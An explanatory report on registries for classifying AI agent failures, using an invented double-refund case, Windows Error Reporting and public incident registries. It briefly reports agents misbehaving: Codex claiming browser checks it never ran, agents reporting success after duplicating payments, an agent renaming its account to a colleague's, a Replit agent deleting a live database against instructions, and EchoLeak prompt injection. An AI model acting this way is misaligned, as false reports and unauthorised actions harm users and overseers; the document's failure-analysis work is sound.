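# Tracking errors by class in deployed AI agents: registries, pattern detection and root causes

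## Failures, causes and classes in AI agents

Error tracking by class groups a system's failures by the defect that causes them, so that one repair can prevent the whole group. Software companies have long handled crash reports and service outages this way. Operators of AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks using software tools, now face the same work under harder conditions. An agent that edits code or answers customers can fail in the same way hundreds of times, and each time a person may correct the result without finding the cause. Tracking by class requires a record of past failures, a way to match new failures to old ones, and a test of whether failures that look alike share a cause.

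### How an agent works

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. It cannot edit a file, run a test or remember an earlier session (*Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering*, 2026). The software around the model, called the harness or sometimes the scaffold, supplies those abilities. According to *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), the harness determines what input the model receives, which tools it may call, how results come back, when checks run, how the system recovers from failures and when a run may stop. A tool is any action the harness makes available, such as a database query, a shell command or a payment request.

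The model, harness and tools work in a loop. The harness sends the model a context containing the task instructions and the history of the run. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call. For a tool call, the harness parses the request, runs the tool, appends the result to the context and sends everything back to the model. The loop repeats until the model gives a final answer or the harness reaches a limit. A coding agent repairing a failing test, for example, might run the test, read the relevant files, edit the code and run the test again. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the order of an agent's steps emerges during the run from the exchange between model and harness, whereas a programmer sets the order in advance in an ordinary program.

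### What a trace contains

A trace, which some researchers call a trajectory or a transcript, is the step-by-step record of one run. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) lists four kinds of information at each step: the model's reasoning, its response or proposed action, the action the agent actually took, and what the environment returned. Agents that resolve issues in software projects often take more than 40 steps, and the trace of a long task can exceed 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), most of them irrelevant to any given failure.

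Products record these steps in different ways, and the OpenTelemetry project publishes shared formats to make the records comparable. In its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, each entry, or span, describes one call to a model. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* extend the format to agent operations.

Even a complete trace does not show for certain whether the task succeeded. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives the example of a flight-booking agent that ends with the message "Your flight has been booked". The outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Checking the database would reveal a missing booking that someone reading only the agent's messages could miss, but it would not explain why the booking is missing.

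### Errors, failures and bugs

Much of the vocabulary comes from dependable computing, the study of systems whose service people can justifiably trust. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as the event in which a service departs from correct service. It defines an error as the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. A fault can lie dormant for years, and many errors never cause a failure.

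Other standards define the same words differently. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) follows ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, an international vocabulary in which an error can be a human mistake and a fault is how that error shows up in the software. An error in this sense comes before the fault, not after it as in the definitions by Avižienis and colleagues.

An error is a wrong or missing step in an agent's run. A failure is a run with a wrong outcome, whether or not it was reported. If an agent sends a malformed tool call, receives an error message and then sends a correct call, the run contains an error but no failure. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, and add that an unauthorised disclosure is a failure even if the final answer is good. An incident is one recorded occurrence of a failure.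 A bug is a lasting defect that keeps producing errors; it may be in the model, the prompt, the harness, a tool or the surrounding work process. The trigger is the condition under which the error occurs, and the symptom is what people see.

The symptom of a failure can be far removed from the first error, as in a published trace that Wang and colleagues analyse. An agent in a simulated software company had to get a repository's location from a colleague, Alex Turner, over the company chat. The agent, which was logged in as an administrator, renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague and then reported for 81 turns that it was still waiting for a reply. The waiting was the symptom, but the first error was the decision to rename an account instead of searching the staff directory. A label such as "agent got stuck" would leave out that error.

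Long gaps between an error and its visible symptom seem to be common. Across 95 failed runs, Wang and colleagues placed the original error a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the visible symptom a median of 67% of the run's length after that. Claude annotated the runs, so the exact figures should be treated with some caution. But in an earlier analysis they cite, of 1,794 coding-agent traces, the first error also typically came early and its symptoms much later.

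The root cause is the defect whose repair stops the failure. It remains a hypothesis until someone repairs the suspected defect and the failure does not recur, so the wording "adjudged or hypothesized" fits agents well. A failure class is a set of incidents that people judge to share a mechanism and to need the same repair.

Symptoms are a poor guide to a failure's class. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) warns developers that different faults can produce similar symptoms. One kind of failure can also show up in several ways, as Chen and colleagues found in bug reports from two open-source coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini-CLI, and two open-source frameworks for building agents, LangChain and CrewAI. In some reports, the model called a valid tool but gave an argument that the harness or tool could not handle. This led to a crash in 11 of 12 such reports for LangChain.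 The most common result was a loop of repeated attempts in Gemini-CLI (13 of 29) and a raw error message in CrewAI (5 of 7). These failures began in the same way, but the harness shaped what the user saw, so an operator who sorted the reports by symptom would put them in different classes.

### Incidents, problems and known errors

IT service management, the discipline of running computer services for an organisation's staff and customers, distinguished events from their causes well before AI agents existed. FitSM's *Part 0* (2016), the vocabulary of a free standard compatible with the better-known ITIL framework, defines an incident as an unplanned disruption of a service or a drop in its quality. It defines a problem as the underlying cause of one or more incidents, where that cause needs further investigation. Incident management restores normal service within an agreed time, while problem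 management looks for the root cause so that the incidents do not recur. For example, a technician who restarts a frozen server resolves the incident without fixing the problem that caused it.

FitSM defines a known error as a problem that nobody has yet corrected but that has a documented workaround. A workaround relieves the symptoms and leaves the root cause in place. Emory University's *Problem Management* page defines it as a problem that staff have successfully diagnosed and for which they have identified either a workaround or a permanent resolution. A team can therefore file a known error it does not understand under FitSM's definition, but not under Emory's.

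Neither definition requires anyone to fix the cause. The software vendor BMC notes that a workaround can become permanent when a full resolution is not viable or costs too much. It advises that every documented workaround clearly state the symptoms and context to which it applies.

A "problem" in IT service management corresponds roughly to a bug in an agent. A registry is a maintained store of incidents and failure classes, with their causes, workarounds and fixes. It resembles the known-error databases that IT departments keep.

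### Why agents are harder to debug

An ordinary program usually does the same thing when given the same input, so a programmer can replay a failure, change a line and check whether the failure is gone. A language model's output, however, varies from run to run. Huo and colleagues describe tests that pass once and fail the next time although nobody has changed the system. The developer may then be unable to tell a genuine defect from random variation in sampling or a temporary condition in the environment. This variation also makes repairs hard to confirm. If a failure occurs in one run in twenty, independently each time, ten runs will show no failure about 60% of the time even without a repair. Developers also can't step through the model's reasoning as they would through lines of code. *When Agents Fail* (2026) attributes this difficulty to the reliance on black-box models.

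Many failures are also silent, meaning that no usable error signal reaches a person unless they investigate. Chen and colleagues collected 255 reports of bugs that appear only when the model responds in a particular way. In the largest group, 108 reports, the agent produced a fluent but wrong result with no crash or warning. In one of these, Codex reported running a series of checks in a browser's developer tools, although the user had never granted access to those tools and the harness had no record of the calls. The fabrication could be found only by comparing the message with the tool log. The true share of silent failures is probably higher, because failures that no user noticed never became bug reports.

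Agents also keep changing while developers try to fix them. A bug may depend on the model version, and the harness changes faster than the model. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) found that five coding-agent harnesses averaged between 1.5 and 18 releases a week, and they show one update that installed automatically. To isolate the effect of the harness, they ran 35 successive releases of one harness, Qwen Code, with the same model on the same 50 programming tasks. Later releases used nearly twice as many tokens and tool calls without solving significantly more tasks, though 50 tasks are too few to rule out a small gain. The experiment shows that an agent's behaviour can change even when its model does not. Users who notice such a change usually blame the model.

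People who agree on the symptom may disagree on where the bug is. In 168 of the 255 reports that Chen and colleagues examined, users complained about the harness or wrote a change to it themselves. Developers merged a harness change in 62 cases, attributed 39 to the model and took part in another 116 without deciding where to make the fix. When Codex overwrote a user's own edits, the user proposed that the harness check a file's version before changing it. An OpenAI developer answered that the team had tried this and that the model had to improve.

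### An invented example: the double refund

In a fictional case, a shop runs an agent that handles refunds, and a customer asks for $40 back on a broken kettle. The agent looks up the order, confirms that it qualifies and calls the payment tool. The payment goes through, but the confirmation takes 35 seconds and the harness waits only 30, so the model receives a message that the request timed out. The model issues the request again. The tool accepts it as a new refund, pays another $40 and confirms at once. The agent then tells the customer that the $40 is on its way. Three weeks later, an accountant notices that the shop refunded $80.

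| Term | In the refund case |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The payment tool times out after the payment has succeeded |
| Error | The agent repeats the request without checking whether the first one succeeded |
| Failure | The customer receives $80 instead of $40 |
| Symptom | The accountant sees two payments for one refund |
| Incident | The shop's record of this one double payment |
| Bug and root cause | The tool accepts a repeated request as a new one |
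| Failure class | All incidents in which a tool acts twice because it cannot recognise a repeated request |

*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) separates timing failures, in which a tool's result comes late or never, from content failures, in which a result arrives but is wrong or unusable. The refund case begins with a timing failure. The agent cannot tell from a timeout alone whether the payment happened, and a retry is harmless only if it did not.

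The shop will probably reverse the extra payment. That is a point fix, which repairs only one occurrence, so the next customer whose refund payment times out may still be paid twice. Someone may then add a line to the prompt that forbids a second request after a timeout. This may well reduce double payments, but it doesn't change the tool, and a customer whose first payment failed would now get nothing. The model may also fail to follow the new line. Failing to follow instructions was the most common model behaviour behind the bugs that Chen and colleagues catalogued, accounting for 67 of the 255.

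Both measures treat the symptom. To remove the bug, the shop has to make the tool recognise repeated requests. Engineers usually do this with an idempotence key, an identifier sent with each request. If the tool has already handled a request with that key, it returns the earlier result instead of paying again. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent's model writes each request afresh, so a retry may differ from the original in content and form, and keys that software derives from the two requests may not match. The shop would do better to use a stable key, such as the refund case number. A class-wide fix would require such a key for every tool that moves money or goods, and would include an automatic check that sends each tool the same request twice.

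The key would not stop every double refund. If the customer wrote in twice and the shop opened two refund cases, each request would have its own key, so both refunds would go through. The accountant would see the same two payments, but the cause would be different.

Practitioners hold four views on how to handle recurring failures like this one. The first is to record and classify each double refund in a registry, along with its trigger, and repair the whole class. The second is to have people read the traces before anyone settles on categories, because ready-made categories can hide unexpected failures. The third is to treat failures as a rate, measuring how often refunds go wrong and reducing that rate to a tolerable level without seeking a cause for each case. The fourth is to have another AI system find the bug from the traces and propose a repair.

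## The case for recording every failure and fixing its class

Supporters of a registry point out that a few bugs usually produce a large share of a system's failures, so an operator who counts failures by class can see where one repair would help most. *Using Large Language Models to Support Automation of Failure Management* (2026) collected six months of failures in the automated pipeline that the software company SAP uses to build and test its HANA database. The 76 failures were spread across 13 jobs, and one job accounted for 22. Those 22 need not share one cause, since the job is only where a failure surfaced, but the count shows an engineer where to look first.

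A registry also lets people find causes that no single record reveals, and it saves them from diagnosing the same bug twice. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) distinguishes between analyzing one incident to reconstruct what happened and why, and analyzing many to find patterns and contributing factors that recur. It warns that collecting incidents alone does not reduce risk. Someone still has to fix the whole class of failure, and the fix may not last. Critics object that sorting failures into classes early can hide ones nobody expected.

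### Windows Error Reporting

The best-documented precedent is Microsoft's Windows Error Reporting. By the late 1990s, tens of millions of computers ran Windows and Office, and the company's programmers could no longer work through crash reports one at a time. In 1999 Microsoft created the system by combining a tool that diagnosed crashes of Windows itself with one that collected a small snapshot of memory when an Office program crashed. *Debugging in the (Very) Large* (Glerum, Kinshumann et al., 2009) describes the system's first ten years, by the end of which about a billion computers ran it.

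The system sorts reports into buckets, each holding reports that probably come from the same bug. Ideally each bug would have exactly one bucket, but Glerum and colleagues know of no algorithm that achieves this. Microsoft approximates it with rules, some of which run on the user's machine and some on its own servers.

When a program crashes, software on the user's machine builds a label from the name and version of the program, the name and version of the module (the component file) where the crash occurred, and the position of the crashing instruction within that module. Two users who hit the same bug in the same version will therefore usually send Microsoft the same label. The position matters most, accounting for 68% of the 25 million buckets in a sample of 300 million reports.

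Some rules split buckets that would otherwise mix several bugs. When a program freezes, one rule traces which part of the program is waiting for which to find the part holding up the rest. Windows XP could not do this, so every freeze of a given program version landed in one bucket. Other rules merge buckets. A program that removes a module from memory too early can crash in many different ways, and one rule puts all these crashes in one bucket.

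Microsoft's servers apply about 500 more rules, and its engineers were adding roughly one a week. The most important rules examine the call stack, the list of functions that were running when the program crashed. The function where the program stopped is often not at fault. For example, a routine that copies memory will crash if another function gives it a bad address. The servers therefore give every function a priority from 0 to 5, with 0 for routines that are never at fault, 1 for the core of the operating system, 4 for most ordinary code and 5 for functions that plainly triggered the error. They assign the crash to the function with the highest priority, or to the most recent one in a tie. Finding the source of an agent's failure requires a similar search through its trace.

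The user's machine first sends only the label. In over 90% of cases, Microsoft already has enough data on that bucket, so it counts the report and requests nothing more. Otherwise, the server requests a minidump, which contains the call stacks, a list of loaded modules and small areas of memory. By default, it tries to collect three memory dumps per bucket every 30 days. Programmers who need more data can request full memory, log files or settings from the next affected machines. One team gathered 100,000 dumps to debug a set of freezes.

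Once programmers have a fix, they link the bucket to a web page with the patch or a workaround. The next user who hits the same bug gets the link straight away, and no programmer has to look at the report. For crashes of the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, 47% of reports led to such a link.

### What Microsoft learned from the counts

Before releasing Office 2010, Microsoft had 9,000 employees test a preview. Three weeks in, the 20 most frequent bugs accounted for 30% to 50% of all error reports, according to a later version of *Debugging in the (Very) Large*. By then programmers had fixed bugs behind more than 22% of the reports. Microsoft sorted the reports into buckets, each meant to hold the reports caused by one bug. For Excel, Outlook, PowerPoint and Word, the rarest quarter of reports was spread across 88% to 93% of all buckets, so fixing a typical bug in that quarter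 would have helped very few users.

Programmers were 4.5 to 5.1 times more likely to fix a bug that the system reported than one that a person reported. Glerum and colleagues attribute this to the content of the reports, since the system records the program's internal state, whereas people describe symptoms. Frequency may also be part of the explanation. Programmers worked first on the bugs with the most reports, so the automatically reported bugs they fixed may have been more common.

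Comparing many error reports can reveal a cause that no single report does. Microsoft began receiving many reports of crashes in the part of Windows that records system events. Call stacks pointed to that code, but it had been reliable, and in such cases Microsoft's programmers look for something else the crashing machines have in common. They found that 96% of the machines ran the same device driver (software that lets Windows control a device) from another company, a far higher share than in all other error reports. Microsoft contacted the company, which found that a bug in the driver was corrupting memory.

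The programmers needed both percentages. If 96% of all computers had run the driver, finding it on 96% of the crashing ones would not have linked it to the crash. If only 30% had run it (an invented figure, as Microsoft gives no exact share), a computer with the driver would have been 56 times as likely to report this crash as one without it. The comparison only showed a correlation, and the driver's maker had to find the bug to confirm the cause. An operator could compare agent versions in the same way if the registry records the versions behind each failure and a separate log records the versions used in all runs.

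Microsoft also used the database to test suspicions. A programmer who suspected a problem with a shared lock, which stops two parts of Windows from using the same resource at once, wrote a query to find which part held the lock. Running the query on 10,000 memory dumps led to a bug fix and a new sorting rule.

Companies that worked through their most frequent bugs saw large drops in crashes. One driver maker started using the system in May 2007 and addressed its 20 most reported issues within 30 days. Within five months, its share of all Windows kernel crashes had fallen from 7.6% to 3.8%. There was no comparison group, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large and fast drop. A processor maker already knew about a fault but didn't know how often it occurred until Microsoft showed it the counts. It then released a fix, and within two days crash reports fell to 20% of their peak.

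These results came despite frequent sorting errors. In the Office preview, up to 37% of PowerPoint reports may have been outside the main bucket for their bug, which made some bugs look rarer than they were. Mixing several bugs in one bucket seems to have been less common. The later version of *Debugging in the (Very) Large* puts the share of wrongly mixed kernel crashes in 2008 at up to 14%. But the twelve monthly percentages in the original version add up to about that figure, and none exceeds 4%, so the true share may be much lower. Programmers also tend to discover a mixed bucket once they fix one of its bugs, because reports of the others keep arriving.

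*ReBucket* (2012) describes Microsoft's later attempt to improve the sorting of crash reports by comparing whole call stacks. Agent failures rarely come with anything as precise as the position of a crashing instruction, so operators have to match them more by meaning, which is harder.

Error reporting supplemented earlier checks and did not replace them. Before the release of Windows Vista, Microsoft's programmers fixed over 100,000 bugs found by automated code analysis. They then fixed another 5,000 that the analysis had missed, which were found through error reports from test versions.

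### A registry for an agent

Unlike crashes, many agent failures do not automatically produce a report, so an agent's registry needs to record how each failure was discovered and where the run first went wrong, as well as the technical conditions.

The record should give the versions of the model, prompt, harness and tools. A tool's version should cover the description that the model reads as well as the code, because a few words in the description can cause or prevent a failure in some models. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gave models a tool call that had timed out and a valid idempotence key for repeating it safely. It also gave them an extra key and varied only that key's description. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 10 of 40 decisions when the extra key was described as a "Candidate recovery key", and in 39 of 40 when it was described as an "Alternative key string". Two other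 models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, chose correctly every time.

Recording a failure's trigger as "timeout" is too vague, because a timed-out payment may have failed, gone through or still be on its way. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested these cases in a simulated set of six services, including billing, email and ticketing. Leading models instructed to act exactly once checked before trying again, so they repeated an action that had already gone through in only 0.5% of runs. When the first request was still on its way, the same check found nothing, and the models duplicated the action in 56% of runs. An operator who recorded only "timeout" might tell the agent to check first and believe that this had solved the problem.

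The record should link to the trace rather than copy it, since a trace can be very long and contain personal data. The operator also has to exempt the trace from scheduled deletion.

A failure record needs separate fields for the symptom and the first wrong step because they are often far apart in the run. If nobody has found the first wrong step, that field should be marked as unknown.

The **consequence** field describes what happened and to whom. It should distinguish actual harm from harm that was prevented or only shown to be possible.

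The agent's own report is a poor source for the registry field that records who noticed a failure and after how long. Li found that in 90% of the runs in which an agent duplicated an action, the agent reported the task as completed. If customers or accountants notice most failures of a class weeks later, the operator probably needs an automatic check for that class.

Registries easily fill up with notes that nobody has linked to a failure class. *RecSys Factory* (2026) describes an agent system that develops recommendation software and stores 400 known pitfalls, only 4 of which are linked to a class. The agent can retrieve the rest only by searching for similar wording, a method that worked badly for finding relevant past experiments. A confidence rating on each link shows later readers whether someone confirmed the match or only thought it likely.

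The workaround tells staff what to do until the failure is fixed. The cause should be labeled "hypothesis" until a repair works, and the fix should be specific enough for someone else to check. "Add an idempotence key" is too vague because it doesn't say how to compute the key. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes it from the agent's identity, the type of action, the content of the request and a time window. Rewording the request changes this key, and so does retrying in the next time window.

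The harness should attach the key rather than leave this to the model. When Li offered a key for every action that changes something, the share of runs with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. In every remaining case, the agent had left the key off its first attempt or changed it on the second. In *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), the software that connects agents to tools requires keys for all tools that change data and returns the earlier result if a key recurs within 24 hours. This covers a whole class of failures, although a later repeat would still go through.

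Each record should name a return test that recreates the trigger and fails if the bug comes back. A good model is Li's simulation, which injects faults such as late confirmations at the boundary between agent and service, then checks the run against a ledger of what happened rather than the agent's final message.

The shop's record of the double refund might read as follows. All details are invented.

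| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number | INC-0112 |
| Versions | Model release of 2 March; prompt 14; harness 2.6, with a 30-second limit; payment tool 5, including its description |
| Trigger | The payment succeeded but its confirmation took 35 seconds; reason for the delay unknown |
| Trace | Link to the run; scheduled deletion suspended |
| Symptom | Two payments of $40 for one refund |
| First wrong step | Step 4: the agent repeated the payment request without checking the first one |
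| Consequence | Actual harm: the shop overpaid $40 |
| Noticed | By an accountant, after three weeks; the agent had reported success |
| Class and confidence | "Tool cannot recognise a repeated request"; high, because the payment log shows two accepted requests with no shared key |
| Workaround | Staff search the payment log daily for refund cases with two payments and reverse the second |
| Cause | The payment tool treats a repeated request as a new one; hypothesis until the fix passes its test |
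| Fix | The harness attaches the refund case number as a key to every payment; the same for all tools that move money or goods |
| Return test | Delay the confirmation beyond 30 seconds and count payments in the ledger; repeat with the payment itself delayed |

### What an outside investigator would need

A company's own staff can fill in most of these fields, but outsiders usually can't. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes what developers should report and keep so that an investigator can explain an incident. It distinguishes three kinds of cause. System factors, such as training data, system prompts and harness code, are in place before the run begins. Contextual factors arise from the particular task, tools and information. Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. The paper uses these cognitive terms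 to describe behaviour and does not assume that agents have minds like ours.

The harness waited only 30 seconds, the payment tool could not recognise a repeated request, and the agent retried without checking. All three contributed to the double refund, and each has a different possible fix.

Ezell and colleagues match each piece of information to the causes it can help identify. Change logs can help identify system factors and tool errors contextual ones. The model's reasoning can help with all three, although it does not always reflect how the model reached its answer. They say the incident report should contain redacted logs, the exact model and system versions, settings such as the random seed, and a description of the tools. In case an investigator asks for more, the developer should also keep the complete logs, a history of changes to the system, and the state of each tool before,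 during and after the agent used it. The shop would benefit from recording tool states, since the payment tool's state shows whether the first payment had gone through.

Their list has no entries for the failure class, the workaround, the fix, the return test or how long the failure went unnoticed, because their report is meant to explain one incident. An operator's record has to stay useful until the bug is gone, and afterwards in case it returns.

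Researchers showed that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal confidential data, a vulnerability known as EchoLeak. Microsoft fixed it, but the public advisories contain neither the logs nor the model's reasoning. Without these, outsiders such as Ezell and colleagues could not tell whether the model mistook the instructions for a user's request or identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. They also could not judge whether the fix was adequate.

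### Opening, merging, splitting and closing a class

A class entry changes as people learn more about the failures in it. Commercial error trackers for ordinary software automate much of this work. Sentry's *Issue Grouping* explains that its tracker computes a fingerprint for each error from information such as the call stack and the error message, and groups errors with the same fingerprint into one issue. For an agent, an incident that matches no existing class can open a provisional one. Datadog marks new issues "for review" until someone has looked at them, according to *Issue States in Error Tracking*, and a registry could mark provisional classes the same way.

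Two classes should become one when a single repair would stop both. The merge must be reversible because it may be wrong. Sentry's *Merging Issues* notes that users can undo a merge by selecting the original fingerprints. It also warns that the software does not learn from merges, so errors with a different fingerprint will still open a new issue. The operator therefore has to change the matching rule as well as merge the entries.

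A class needs splitting when a repair stops only some of its failures. The shop's idempotence key, for instance, would not stop a double refund caused by two refund cases. That incident belongs in a new class because it needs a different repair, a check for duplicate cases. Older incidents may belong there too, but staff can find them only if the traces still exist. Microsoft kept its kernel minidumps for six months and re-sorted the affected ones whenever it changed the sorting rules.

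Operators should close a class when the fix is live and the return test passes, not when they have found a workaround. One successful test is rarely enough. If a bug doubles one in every 20 timed-out payments, the test must pass 59 times in a row before the chance of missing the bug by luck falls below 5%. Microsoft checked that reports of a bug declined after a fix, and that the repaired version appeared in reports of other problems. The second check matters because reports of a bug can also decline when people stop using the program.

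If the failure happens again, its class should reopen under its old number, with its history intact. Sentry reopens a resolved issue as soon as the error recurs, according to *What does resolving actually do?*, a thread on the company's forum. However, Sentry's *Why are some reccuring events not resulting in a regression* explains that the issue stays closed if a programmer marked it as resolved in a particular release and the new errors do not specify a release. A missing version number can therefore hide the return of a bug. The risk is greater for agents, because an agent's version consists of a model, a prompt, a harness and several tools that all change separately.

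Some operators keep permanent checks for failures they have already seen. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes one agent system that publishes 22 incident reviews, a catalogue of failure types and 827 automatic checks.

### What logging costs in privacy

An agent's trace may contain a customer's messages, address and payment details, and passwords the agent used. Microsoft faced a milder version of this privacy problem with memory dumps, which can include whatever the user was working on. It asked users for consent, blanked out serial numbers, collected as little working memory as it could and allowed its staff to use the data only to improve software. The short labels helped most, because over 90% of reports contained nothing else.

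Even the labels drew criticism. Microsoft sent them unencrypted on the grounds that they contained no customer data. After the security company Websense used error reports to detect unknown attacks, Virus Bulletin's *Windows Error Reporting used to discover new attacks* (2014) argued that there was no excuse for sending such reports in readable form. A label names a program and its version, which could help an attacker learn what software a target runs.

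Operators of agents can also collect little at first, but they need to save the full data when a failure happens. Microsoft could wait for more data because another computer would soon crash in the same way. A small shop may see a double refund only once a year, so it cannot wait for the next one. After a kernel crash, Windows Vista saved the full memory on the user's machine and sent Microsoft only a minidump, and Microsoft could ask for the rest later. A shop could likewise keep full traces in a secure store for a limited time and put only short, redacted extracts in the registry.

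Limiting how long logs are kept involves a trade-off. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for a default period, extending it when an incident needs investigation, and choosing a longer period for risky uses such as purchases. They cite Anthropic, which in 2025 kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default. With that limit, the accountant who found the double refund after three weeks would have had nine days left to save the trace. Some customers have agreements that the provider will keep no data, which may leave it unable to investigate a failure.

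Sharing records between companies adds to the risk. More than 120 organisations, including Nvidia and Cisco, are developing a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) announced a draft for the exchange in August. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would report certain security incidents and near misses confidentially within four business days. SAFE would then look for recurring failures and recommend shared safeguards. Members would also have to preserve prompts, traces, permissions and credentials. These would help investigators, but stored credentials are also an obvious target for thieves.

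### A public registry of agent incidents

Public registries avoid some of these problems by using only information that is already public. One of them, the Agent Incident Registry, covers AI agents specifically. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) reports that the registry held 487 records as of 5 September 2026, covering events that became public between 2022 and 2026. The authors work for a company that sells security products for agents, which they disclose as a conflict of interest.

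Its counting rules would suit a private registry too. The paper drew 602 candidates from 17 kinds of source, such as security advisories, court records and the press, then merged 115 duplicates. Several reports of one event count as one record, so that a widely reported failure doesn't look like a frequent one. An attack campaign with many victims also counts as one record. A vulnerability and its later exploitation count as two only if the exploitation has its own source and raises a separate question of harm.

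Each record has a permanent number, such as AIR-2025-0061, that is never reused. When two records are merged, the old number leads to the surviving one. Every record also needs a retrieved source and a quotation from it that supports the event. Another 52 leads were set aside because they lacked such support. A second person checked all the records but could see the first person's labels, so the check does not show how often two people would independently agree.

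The registry marks a field as unknown when the source lacks the information, because an empty field could mean either that there was no safeguard or that nobody had looked. For 390 of the 487 records, the sources do not show how any safeguards performed. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), an analysis of 1,901 AI incidents, similarly requires coders to support each label with words from the source or enter "unknown".

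Kumar and colleagues also separate realised harm, in which someone suffered a real consequence, from harm that researchers only showed to be possible. In July 2025 a coding agent on the Replit platform reportedly deleted a company's live database despite repeated instructions not to change anything. That counts as realised harm. EchoLeak counts as demonstrated, because there is no documented case of a customer losing data. The distinction closely follows how an event became public:

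| How the event became public | Records | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt in actual use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure without any attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Vulnerability disclosed to the vendor or public | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

A registry like this can show developers what their tests leave out. The paper compares it with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 tests for agents. In every test, an attacker plants instructions in the data that the agent reads, so none of the tests would reproduce the 92 failures that happened without an attacker, or catch the double refund.

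### Why a public registry cannot give failure rates

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of runs in which they could have occurred. A public registry lacks the number of runs, and its count of failures is incomplete in ways that nobody can measure, so it can't provide a failure rate. The website of Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* says, "Counts track who publishes, not who gets attacked."

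Many incidents never become public. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* argues that current rules do not reliably ensure that companies report incidents or that independent parties investigate them. When OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, California officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting.

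In 336 of the registry's records, a generative AI agent took the action in question, and 81 of these (24%) involved realised harm. That share depends on which sources supplied the records. It rises to 31% without the largest source, an independent research site, and to 40% without the ten largest. The 24% is therefore not a measure of how often agents cause harm, or even of how often their failures do.

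Comparisons between types of agent are also unreliable, because the records come from different sources. Among those 336 records, realised harm occurred in 8% of cases with assistants and 54% with fully autonomous agents. But most records of assistants come from researchers who disclosed a vulnerability, while most records of fully autonomous agents come from actual use. When Kumar and colleagues recalculated the shares for the full catalogue as if every group had the same mix of sources, they got 42% for assistants and 45% for fully autonomous agents. Autonomy may still matter, but these records are not enough to establish whether it does.

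Basu's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* quotes an email in which Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, contrasts this with air travel. He points out that the US government collects data on accidents and knows how safe flying is "on a per mile basis". Nobody has a comparable figure for agents in general.

An operator can calculate a failure rate for its own agent if it also counts the runs that went well. Suppose a shop's agent processed 12,000 refunds in a year, the payment tool timed out in 60 of them, and staff found that 3 of those timeouts led to double payments. The rate is one double payment in 4,000 refunds, or one in 20 timeouts. The shop can use the first rate to judge how much the bug matters, and the second to decide how many times to run the test for whether the bug has returned. Both rates are minimums, because they include only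 the double payments that somebody noticed.

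## The case for reading failures before sorting them

People can mistake the name of a failure class for an explanation when nobody has found out what happened. If the shop's staff had filed the double refund under "agent ignored a tool error", the entry would only have described the second payment request in disapproving terms, and an engineer reading it would have checked the prompt instead of the payment tool. Supporters of reading first want people to go through a sample of traces, write down in their own words what went wrong, and then decide on categories.

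Researchers who study accidents in aviation and medicine argued about whether to read failures before sorting them long before anyone ran AI agents. Sidney Dekker, a professor of human factors (the study of how people work with technology), has sharply criticized error classification.

### Dekker's objections to error categories

In *Punishing People or Learning from Failure?*, Dekker points out that people use the word "error" for the cause of a failure, for the failure itself, and for a departure from some standard such as a written procedure. A database that mixes these meanings counts different things together. In the refund case, one employee might record the agent's repeated request as the error, while another might record the overpayment. A registry can avoid this confusion with separate fields for the symptom, the first wrong step and the cause.

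Even with clear fields, people must decide which category an error belongs to. *Doctors Are More Dangerous Than Gun Owners* (Dekker, 2007) describes a scheme for observing airline crews that separates "procedure errors", made while carrying out a prescribed sequence, from "proficiency errors", which come from a lack of skill or practice. Entering the wrong altitude in the flight computer fits both categories.

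Observers may not agree on what went wrong. Dekker cites a 2001 study by Erik Hollnagel and René Amalberti, in which psychologists and air traffic controllers watched other controllers at work and recorded their errors. Both groups had the same training in the same recording scheme, but they noted different numbers and kinds of errors, and very few errors appeared on both lists. The psychologists tended to blame mental lapses, while the observing controllers pointed to working conditions such as equipment and staffing. The controllers being watched disagreed with both groups and said the supposed errors were deliberate ways of handling problems.

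Dekker also doubts that counting errors measures safety, and illustrates this with a deliberately absurd calculation. The United States had about 700,000 doctors, and medical errors killed an estimated 44,000 to 98,000 people a year, or up to 0.14 deaths per doctor. Its 80 million gun owners caused about 1,500 accidental deaths a year, or 0.000019 per owner. By this measure, a doctor is about 7,500 times as likely as a gun owner to kill someone by mistake. The comparison ignores how many people doctors treat, how ill those people are and how many they save.

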